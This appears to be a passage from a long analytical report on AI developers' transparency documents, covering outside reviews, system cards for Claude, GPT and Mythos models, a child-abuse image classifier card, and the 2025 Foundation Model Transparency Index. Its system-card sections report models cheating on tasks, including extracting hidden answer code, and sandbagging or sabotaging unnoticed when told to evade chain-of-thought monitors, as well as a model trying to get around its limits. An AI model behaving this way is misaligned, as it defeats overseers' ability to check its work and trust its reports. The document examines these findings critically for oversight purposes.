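OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to act as outside reviewers of its retraining method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and tests, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the highly urgent ones.

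Some of these changed the evidence as well as the wording. OpenAI added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried stronger supporting software in the hacking tests. The card gives its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and select the best | It had already tried this in part and expected little further gain |
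| Drop ProtocolQA from the tests that determine the risk level, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | It gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and wider changes to the criteria were beyond the scope of this release |
| Estimate how far an open model could help an attacker by answering what closed models refuse | Closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little |

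The first reason is the weakest. OpenAI warns elsewhere in the card that its hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better supporting software "could substantially increase observed performance". The second recommendation concerned the skill on which gpt-oss-120b had fallen short of High. Keeping ProtocolQA may still have been right, since the new test of the same skill gave the same result.

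This is a rare record of outside criticism and a developer's response, but it is the developer's own summary. The card does not quote the reviewers or identify who made each recommendation, and it does not explain what happened to the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not act on. The reviewers examined the method, and nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI asked them whether it should release the model.

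#### Who approved the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the retraining tests and agreed that the model had not reached High. The card does not name the group's members, record how they reached this view, or identify who made the final decision. It lists more than 100 contributors alphabetically, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, but does not give their roles. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Readers therefore know one reason for the release, but not what else OpenAI considered or whether anyone argued against it.

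### Other open-weight releases

Nearly three months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same models that label content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) gives new results from ordinary safety tests but does not repeat the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no biological or hacking data. This was reasonable for a small change made soon afterwards, but the argument would be weaker a year later, when an attacker might have better methods of retraining the same weights.

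The account of the release in the 2026 report on Apertus 1.5 is the closest to the one in the gpt-oss card, but the two developers considered quite different attackers.

| | gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Apertus 1.5 (Swiss team, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined attacker | Skilled and well funded, with specialist data | At home, without laboratory equipment |
| Altered copies | Retrained to comply with harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking | Edited to suppress refusals |
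| Red-teaming | SecureBio red-teamed the model for biological risk, and the card summarises its findings | The team red-teamed the models in five languages, and outside organisations had early access |
| Risk threshold | "High" capability, with target scores on some tests | A risk that was both likely and severe could block release, with no fixed number |
| Approval | An internal committee reviewed the tests, but the card does not name who approved the release | The safety lead made a recommendation, but the report does not name who approved the release |

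The developers' assumptions about attackers affected which tests they ran. OpenAI's assumption led it to spend most of its effort on biology, while the Swiss team's led it to leave out biological weapons. A reader who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that Apertus had been tested for biological weapons risks and passed. The difference may partly reflect resources, since few developers have OpenAI's training software or access to specialists. But anyone can download either model, and a developer cannot ensure that attackers will be no better equipped than it assumed.

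The Swiss team's edited copies were also a milder test than OpenAI's retrained ones, so a developer that reports tests on "unrestricted" copies should explain how it made them.

These assessments matter more as open models improve at hacking. No model broke into OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025, but in 2026 Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated attack in one attempt. Although the simulations differ, a developer with a model like K3 could not repeat OpenAI's finding that no model succeeded. Later developers also do not always publish comparable tests. Z.ai reported none on GLM-5.2's hacking skills or safeguards, though CAISI could use the weights to run its own.

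### A classifier that outsiders cannot test

That remedy fails when the test material is illegal to possess. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI launched a model on 16 November 2026 that detects images of child sexual abuse. Comparing hashes, as LAION did with its dataset, finds only known abuse images. To find new ones, websites need a classifier, which estimates from the image itself how likely it is to show abuse. Kumari writes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI offers its classifier free to vetted organisations through its API.

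Buyers of classifiers that detect new child abuse images have had very little information about them. François and colleagues count fewer than five such commercial products. Some developers train on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids illegal training data but can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the image has no explicit nudity. Buyers usually cannot find out which method a product uses. François and colleagues attribute the shortage of information to a lack of competition, since a company with few rivals has little to gain from publishing its error rates. They asked developers to publish model cards that report results by skin tone, gender, age and region, and separately for real and AI-generated images.

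OpenAI published one with its classifier seven months later. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, describe it as the first of its kind. Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2018 proposal, is among the co-authors of both articles. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. The card describes the data in general terms, the model's architecture and intended use, its known limitations, and its performance on two measures:

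- precision = abuse images flagged ÷ all images flagged
- recall = abuse images flagged ÷ all abuse images

A website can raise recall by lowering the score at which it flags images, but it will usually flag more innocent ones too, which lowers precision and gives human reviewers more to check.

The most important result in the card is a difference in recall. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black children and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups, so the miss rate is roughly two and a half to four times as high for Black children. They do not establish the cause. The test images may not represent those that circulate online, and American racial categories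 are an imperfect guide to how people look. But a website that knows about the gap can send more of the doubtful images to human reviewers. A single average would have hidden the gap, as it would have hidden the smile detector's errors on older men.

OpenAI's headline figures concern precision instead. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the images that the classifier flagged in real use as new abuse material. OpenAI also estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images, and says its flags are about twice as likely to be correct. The last two claims are one finding, because finding the same number among 52% as many flags almost doubles precision (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). This helps reviewers, who must look at every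 flagged image, but the figures don't cover images that both tools miss.

An outside researcher who doubted a figure in the gpt-oss card could download the model and repeat many of the tests. Testing the classifier this way requires lawful access to abuse images, and vetted users who try it on their own websites will mostly learn about the images it flags. The evidence on the images it misses therefore comes almost entirely from its card. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing a result that invites criticism and perhaps legal liability, and note that other developers' tools may be no better. The lack of a similar disclosure is therefore not a good reason to prefer a rival product.

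An organisation that already holds such material lawfully could check the figures without releasing the images by running the classifier on its own collection and publishing the error rates. NCMEC could do this with cases that OpenAI did not use. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, which other developers use for training, to perform quite differently. Testing OpenAI's classifier on the British images would show whether the gap in recall is specific to the American test data.

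## System cards for closed models

Customers of a closed model can't retrain it, read its activations or switch off its filters. They rely on the system card for most of what they know about what happened before a release. In it, the developer describes the model, its safeguards, the tests the developer ran and the reasons for releasing the model. The most detailed cards contain far more about a developer's safety work than any set of weights could. But the developer runs most of the tests, chooses which results to publish, and wants to sell the model.

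### From models to systems

Meta used the name "system card" in February 2022 for a prototype that explained how Instagram ranked the posts in a user's feed. Several models and ordinary software produced the ranking together, so a separate card for each model would not have explained why a particular post came first. That April, OpenAI published a similar document on its image generator DALL·E 2. It covered the model's faults, such as stereotyped pictures of certain professions, as well as the prompt filters, the content rules and the limits on who could use the preview.

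OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, set the pattern for language models. More than 50 outside experts had red-teamed the model, and OpenAI printed answers from an early version beside those from the launch version, so readers could see what the added safety work had changed. OpenAI left the model's size and the make-up of its training data out of the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety. Most later cards for closed models have also covered testing in detail but included little about how the developer built the model.

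By 2026, a description of the weights alone would leave out much of what a customer encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so someone who asks it about a software flaw may be reading the older model's answer. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's standing instructions than when reached directly through the API. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a card for the model alone could not distinguish the public version from the restricted one.

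### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published its system card the same day. Most findings in Anthropic's summary are comparisons with earlier Claude models. For instance, Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities.

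In tests on harmful conversations, Opus 5.5 performed about as well overall as Opus 5. It gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests, mainly on illegal drugs and similar substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). Anthropic released the model with these regressions, so it evidently found them acceptable. A company choosing between models can use results like these, particularly if its product involves people's locations or political content.

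Readers of a system card need to distinguish results for the product from results for the model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, using software tools to act on a computer, without the extra safeguards that apply to customers. Of all the models compared, it helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or could serve either attack or defence, and it refused malicious requests least often. A greater general willingness to follow instructions would explain both results. They make the filters around the model more important, and filters are easier to change than weights. Anthropic has for now set its hacking filters to block more than it would like while it tries to reduce false alarms, so the system described in the card is due to change.

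Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" copy with reduced safety training and measured how well it could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The copy was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The Apertus team edited copies of its own model for a similar purpose, but outsiders could repeat that experiment because the model is open. Only the developer of a closed model can make such a copy or decide to give others access to it.

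The summary reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in red-teaming. How reassuring this is depends on how long the testers tried, what tools they had and how Anthropic defines "critical".

#### Measuring alignment

The main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated situations and scores what it does. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks can show whether a model will cheat when it cannot succeed honestly.

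In another test, Anthropic measured how often the model tried to get around the limits it had been given. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 did so about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and self-reported. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting rate. An 85% cut would leave three attempts per 1,000 runs if Opus 5 had made 20, but 30 if it had made 200. The count also excludes any attempt that the model concealed and the testers missed.

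A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The September card for Opus 5.5 takes its overall alignment finding from that report, and Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. But in the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic had described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Someone who read only the September card could miss that the company had become less confident over the summer.

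#### Terms for outside testers

Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and gave the model five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Opus 5.5 was being developed. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

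METR worked without payment, which removes one motive for a favourable report. It drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Readers cannot compare the draft with the published version.

OpenAI's terms for testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave METR more access but the company more control. METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. In the approved post, METR still reported that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found so much cheating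 that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

This shows that a company's right of approval does not block every unwelcome result. Readers still can't tell what else the post would have contained without it, and the next company to receive a bad finding may be less willing to allow its publication.

### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated AI research. The concern is that models could speed up the development of their successors so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic measures this by the pace of its own progress and looks for a sustained doubling caused by AI:

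acceleration = pace of progress with AI ÷ pace with the same staff and computers but no AI.

One of METR's five tasks was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It is a sensible test of research skill, but the threshold is a doubling of the whole company's pace of research, and a model could do superbly on a coding test without achieving that. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research team's time and a model makes it ten times faster. The team's work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so the team progresses about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below the threshold.

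Someone therefore has to judge what the scores mean for the company. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5.1 in AI research but was still far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. It said the external testing was consistent with these conclusions. The table shows what a reader has to take on trust at each stage.

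| Stage | What the public documents contain | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Task | METR names its tasks, the length of its access and the questions it asked | That the time and access were enough to bring out what the model could do |
| Score | Anthropic places the model at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 | The comparison, since few outsiders can use Mythos 5.1 |
| Threshold | A sustained doubling in pace caused by AI | Anthropic's internal measures, and its estimate of the pace without AI |
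| Decision | The model falls short of the threshold, and Anthropic released it | That the people who approved the release saw this evidence and gave it proper weight |

The third stage is the weakest. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so even its own staff can only estimate the fraction's denominator. The tests help less than they once did, because the newest models score near the top of many of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That is harsh, since staff who work with a model every day learn things that a test would miss, but a finding above the threshold would also disrupt their work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are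 becoming harder to measure in public models generally, not just in Anthropic's.

System cards show almost nothing about the last stage, the decision to release a model. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has a section on how the company decides on releases, but it describes the usual procedure and doesn't record what anyone argued about a particular model.

#### When the threshold changes

The finding on chemical and biological weapons depends on a definition that Anthropic has revised. The company's CB-1 level concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gives it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. One reason for placing it below CB-2 is that it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level and that limit its ability to "substitute for scarce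 human expertise".

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, had objected to this test in the spring. He writes that a model used to count if it could significantly help people trying to make such weapons, but now counts only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists. The new threshold is harder to reach, since a model might help a skilled team a great deal without replacing its best virologist. Mowshowitz also notes that the policy itself called the change a revision, while the card for Opus 4.8 called it a clarification.

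Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise the definition, since a vague phrase like "significantly help" is difficult to test. But a reader who compares the findings in two cards needs to know whether the definition changed between them. In the example of a cryptographic commitment to a risk threshold, the auditor could detect such a change, but readers of system cards have to notice the new wording themselves.

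### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a full system card and a short summary of it. The first of seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

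A finding above a threshold reveals more about a developer's decisions than a finding below one, because the developer then has to act. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company first opened the model to a limited set of organisations and kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The overview also lists internal measures: stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints, monitoring of everything it does, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. These partly answer the sixth governance question, on what happened in-house, but the overview does not identify who decided the measures were sufficient.

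Five of the overview's seven points are favourable comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol or announcements of new protections. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The sample is large, but the overview doesn't state how many flags either model received, so Astra's total could still be high enough to be a problem for a model with its abilities.

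OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chains of thought. Its model Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

OpenAI stresses that it mostly saw this when it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, the finding affects how far readers can rely on the rest of the card. A score on a dangerous-capability test is an upper limit on risk only if the model is trying, and the monitors are one way to check that it is. OpenAI found that this check had become less reliable. No transparency law required OpenAI to include this in a seven-point summary, and outsiders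 would have found it very hard to discover because they do not normally see the raw chain of thought.

### Google's shorter cards

Google still uses the name "model card" and keeps the document short. Its card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, describes the training data in general terms, lists benchmark scores, and gives the results of several safety tests as changes from the previous model. It also states that the model reached none of the critical capability levels in Google's safety framework. A separate report gives more of the reasoning behind that finding.

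In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Google's card with Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, which was released the same month and which he puts at 150 pages. The contrast is fair for a reader who opens only the card, but less fair to Google, which had moved some of the material into a second report. Anthropic similarly takes the alignment finding for Opus 5.5 from its Risk Report.

The more serious weakness is the use of relative scores. If a card reports that unsafe answers fell by ten percentage points, the rate might have fallen from 12% to 2% or from 60% to 50%, and a customer would treat those two models very differently. OpenAI's overview of Astra also reports relative scores, but readers can look for the underlying figures in the full system card (OpenAI, 2026).

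### A long report on a withheld model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not offer for general use. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies access so that they could repair important software first.

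Anthropic published a great deal about its testing of Mythos Preview but did not release the model for outsiders to test. Z.ai did almost the reverse with GLM-5.2, which anyone could download but which came with no results on hacking or safeguards. Anthropic also gave an unusually clear account of its decision to withhold Mythos Preview, since the danger it described was the reason for that decision.

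In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for all of this. He thinks this is reasonable because the company had publicly identified many bugs, large technology and security firms had agreed to take part, and a false claim would soon have been exposed. This is a good argument about hacking, where the owner of a program can confirm that a reported flaw exists. It doesn't apply to claims about the model's motives, which no partner can confirm by repairing a bug.

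Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but warned that its failures could be the most dangerous, because people would give such a capable model more important work and watch it less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, replied that a sufficiently capable model will work out what its examiners want to see, so high scores show little about what it would do outside the tests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that Anthropic had trained away the visible signs of unwanted strategic thinking without understanding what caused them.

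Mowshowitz takes a position between the critics and the company. He thinks the tests were numerous and varied enough that a severe problem would be hard to hide, and he accepted Anthropic's view of this model. But he also thinks a model could pass all of them with fairly simple strategies if it had settled on those strategies during training. He thinks the card's own experiment with a "model organism", a model to which researchers deliberately add a fault for study, confirms this. If he is right, the card is good evidence only against clumsy deception.

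During the dispute, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended the card as fairly open about the fact that current methods would not be adequate for a superintelligent model. He added that his first drafts had been blunter about this and that, with more time, he would have pushed for somewhat different language. A finished card presents one agreed view, and readers learned of this disagreement only because he mentioned it in public. Colleagues soften one another's drafts in any organisation, and nothing suggests that anyone suppressed a result.

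Anthropic then used Mythos Preview as a comparison for models that it did release. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of Mythos Preview, its most capable model. Customers could test Opus 4.8 but not Mythos Preview. The comparison also set a very high limit, since Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use. Anthropic therefore needed the more specific tests in the card to show that Opus 4.8 was safe enough.

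In June, Anthropic introduced a division into two forms with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the less restricted form only to a few trusted partners. It later kept the division for the 5.1 models.

### Late and missing cards

Three prominent models came out in 2025 without a card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later, having explained that the first release was experimental. Critics complained that the six-page card contained little about safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because this was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card about six weeks later. In the meantime, an adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public.

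Google's explanation is the least persuasive, because calling a model experimental does not make it safer, and people could already use this one. OpenAI had a better case, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested probably adds little risk. But the developer alone decided what counted as a frontier model, and therefore which models needed a published account.

The main 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI appeared more promptly. The cards for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both carry the date of the model's release. Supporting documents sometimes came later. Anthropic had already published and corrected its card for Opus 4.6 on 6 February, but its report on the model's sabotage risk followed on 10 February. Anyone deciding in the first few days whether to use the model did not have that report.

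OpenAI has also begun to cover new releases by adding appendices to an existing card. On 22 September, it added one to the Astra card on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. This is better than publishing nothing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, and it avoids repeating tests that still apply. But an agent that is always running may cause problems that a chatbot doesn't, so the value of the dots appendix depends on whether OpenAI tested for them.

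Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that staff use only internally may never get one. Anthropic's August Risk Report partly fills this gap with notes on unreleased models.

### Page counts and corrections

Anthropic's system cards have grown quickly. Mowshowitz puts the Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, at 150 pages and, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, puts the card for that model, from six months later, at 244. OpenAI's GPT-4 card was 60 pages long. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI does not produce "giant doorstops" like Anthropic's, and that its GPT-5.5 card seemed stingy after he had read Anthropic's latest two.

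Six pages are too few to report the methods and results of a serious set of safety tests, but beyond that, length is a poor measure of what a system card discloses about risk. Ordinary benchmarks and statistical tables can fill many pages without adding anything about risk. The decisive argument may also be in another document. The alignment finding for Opus 5.5 takes up one sentence of the card's summary, while the Risk Report covers misalignment in more than 60 pages. A short passage can also disclose something important, as when OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability in a few paragraphs.

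Few customers will read a 244-page system card before choosing a model. Anthropic (2026) condenses each card into a summary table on its Transparency Hub. This makes the main results easier to find, but it also means the developer selects what to report a second time.

The lists of corrections in the cards are short and often more informative than the main text. Some corrections are trivial, such as a benchmark score that Anthropic lowered from 70.7% to 70.6%. Others change what a result means. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic first stated that the model had a limit of one million tokens in one test, then corrected this to no limit. A score reached without a limit is less impressive and may be more expensive to reproduce. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after release because it had run the original test with the wrong settings.

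The most revealing correction concerns training data. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 had stated that the only puzzles it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, were those in the public training set. In fact, Anthropic had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on part of the mixture. The published scores came from a separate set of puzzles not used in training, so the error did not give the model the answers to those, but it did change how much practice the model had had with similar puzzles. If the model had been fully open, a reader could have found the mistake by searching the training data, but here only Anthropic could correct it.

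## Measured disclosure: open and closed developers compared

Anthropic publishes long accounts of its tests but keeps its weights private, while Z.ai did almost the reverse with GLM-5.2. Two companies are too few to show whether developers generally offer one kind of disclosure instead of the other. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the same 100 questions, which allows a comparison between those that publish weights and those that do not.

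### How the Index works

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether a company has disclosed a particular fact, and each yes earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens once customers are using it, such as monitoring and the rules on acceptable use.

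The process took most of 2025:

1. In late April, the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports on their own disclosures. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search, and the researchers checked everything it found.
2. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.
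3. Each company received its provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

The scores apply to each company's main model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4. Most of these companies have since replaced the documents that the ranking describes. The 2025 Index appears to be the latest edition, and Wan and colleagues' paper kept that name when a journal published it in 2026.

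Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41, down 17 points in a year. The two years' scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing facts they had given in 2024. AI21 Labs had stated that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025, neither company gave this information.

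### Facts about the model and facts about its safety

Three of the Index's categories separate what comes with the files from what a developer has to write down:

- Model information (four indicators) covers basic properties such as size, a detailed description of the architecture, any earlier models that this one derives from, and the time and computing power needed to run it.
- Risks (five indicators) covers the risks the company considered, the results of its risk tests, the code and prompts for repeating those tests, the outsiders who evaluated the model before release, and the outsiders hired to look for risks.
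- Mitigations (five indicators) covers the safety measures added in post-training, the risk that each one addresses, how well they work, the code and prompts for checking this, and the protection of the weights against theft.

The table gives the percentage of indicators that each company met in these categories, and its total score out of 100.

| Company | Weights | Model information | Risks | Mitigations | Total |
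|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Meta | Open | 75 | 20 | 0 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open | 75 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Writer | Closed | 75 | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 60 | 80 | 46 |
| Google | Closed | 0 | 20 | 40 | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | 0 | 40 | 60 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0 | 60 | 80 | 35 |
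| Mistral | Closed | 0 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

(In one passage the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals in the table produce its published average of 40.69.)

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers in 2025, each met three of the four indicators on model information, while Anthropic met one and OpenAI met none. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on risks and mitigations. Each met three of the five risk indicators and four of the five mitigation indicators, while none of the three open developers met more than one in either category.

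The open developers earned their points on model information with little work beyond the release itself. Nobody can run a downloaded model without its architecture, so a company that publishes usable weights has already disclosed the model's size and much of its design. Publishing weights doesn't earn points for risk tests, because someone has to run the tests, write up the results and get permission to publish them.

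The mitigation scores slightly favour closed developers, because one indicator, protection against theft, matters much less to a company that gives its weights away. Removing that indicator would barely change the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI would score three out of four, DeepSeek one, and Alibaba and Meta none.

The way the researchers gathered the information is a more serious complication. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high, on average, as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Companies know things that outsiders cannot find, and those willing to write a report may be more open anyway. A fair comparison needs companies that took part in the same way. OpenAI and Meta both wrote their own reports. OpenAI scored 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations, while Meta scored 20% and 0%. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not write reports, but both replied to their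 provisional scores. Anthropic also scored 60% and 80%, while DeepSeek scored 20% on both. Who wrote the reports therefore does not fully explain the gap between these open and closed developers.

### Why open developers average higher

Other companies do not fit this pattern. IBM published weights and met every indicator on model information and risks, and four of the five on mitigations. xAI and Midjourney published no weights and met none of the indicators in any of the three categories. Whether a company publishes weights evidently does not determine whether it explains its safety work.

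The five developers that release model weights averaged 80% on model information, while the eight closed developers averaged 12.5%. On risks, the open developers averaged 40% and the closed developers 27.5%. On mitigations, the closed developers scored higher, averaging 40% to the open developers' 32%. With so few companies, one or two unusual ones could easily produce the gaps on risks and mitigations. Only the gap on model information is large enough to be convincing, and the released files themselves explain most of it.

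The five open developers also had a higher average total, 50 against 34.9 for closed developers. Wan and colleagues find that open developers lead in all three parts of the Index, most of all on the resources used to build the model. But much of the lead in the average total comes from IBM, and without it the open average falls to 38.8. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, below the closed median of 37.

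Whom a company sells to may explain the high scores better than whether it publishes its weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risk, so it asks about training data and safety tests before buying. This would account for Writer, which came second without publishing its weights. Amazon fits the explanation less well, because it also focuses on business customers but scored only 39. Four companies are too few to settle the question.

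A company's release policy can also change between editions. In 2024, the researchers scored Mistral on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and gave it 55 points. In 2025, they scored it on Medium 3, a closed model, and gave it 18. Closing the weights directly accounted for only one of the 37 lost points. Mistral lost most of the others because it also disclosed less about how it had built the model and about many other topics.

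### What a point establishes

The researchers award points for disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company's statements are true or that its tests were good. Writer scored 100% on usage data, although no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its model. A company could earn a point by stating that it lacked the information and naming whoever held it. Writer and IBM both said they knew little about how intensively their business customers used their models. The rule is reasonable, since a company cannot publish figures it does not have, but a reader who sees "100%" is likely to expect some.

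The same problem affects the risk scores. IBM's risk tests gave a score between 0.81 and 0.87 on each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and deception. The heading on these results names Granite 3.0, although the Index scored IBM on Granite 3.3. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a controlled trial of how far AI helps people to plan and acquire biological weapons. Each company earned one point for publishing its risk tests. IBM earned another because outsiders could repeat its tests, whereas they could not repeat Anthropic's from its report. IBM's 100% on risks and Anthropic's 60% therefore show that IBM disclosed more of the facts on the list, not that it looked harder for dangerous abilities.

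Every indicator also counts equally, so a company loses as many points for not disclosing how much water it used in training as for not disclosing the results of its risk tests. For someone concerned only with safety, the category scores are more useful than the total. Google's total is six points higher than OpenAI's, even though Google scores much lower on both risks and mitigations.

Several indicators are similar to the six governance questions. Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, and seven disclosed the stages of a model's release. Three published an organisation chart of the teams that built and released the model. Another indicator covers whether an internal or external body reviews important issues before deployment. But a company can meet all of these with general policies. It can describe its safety committee without disclosing what the committee concluded about a particular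 model, and publish a risk threshold without showing how close the model came to it.

### Publishing a result and publishing a test

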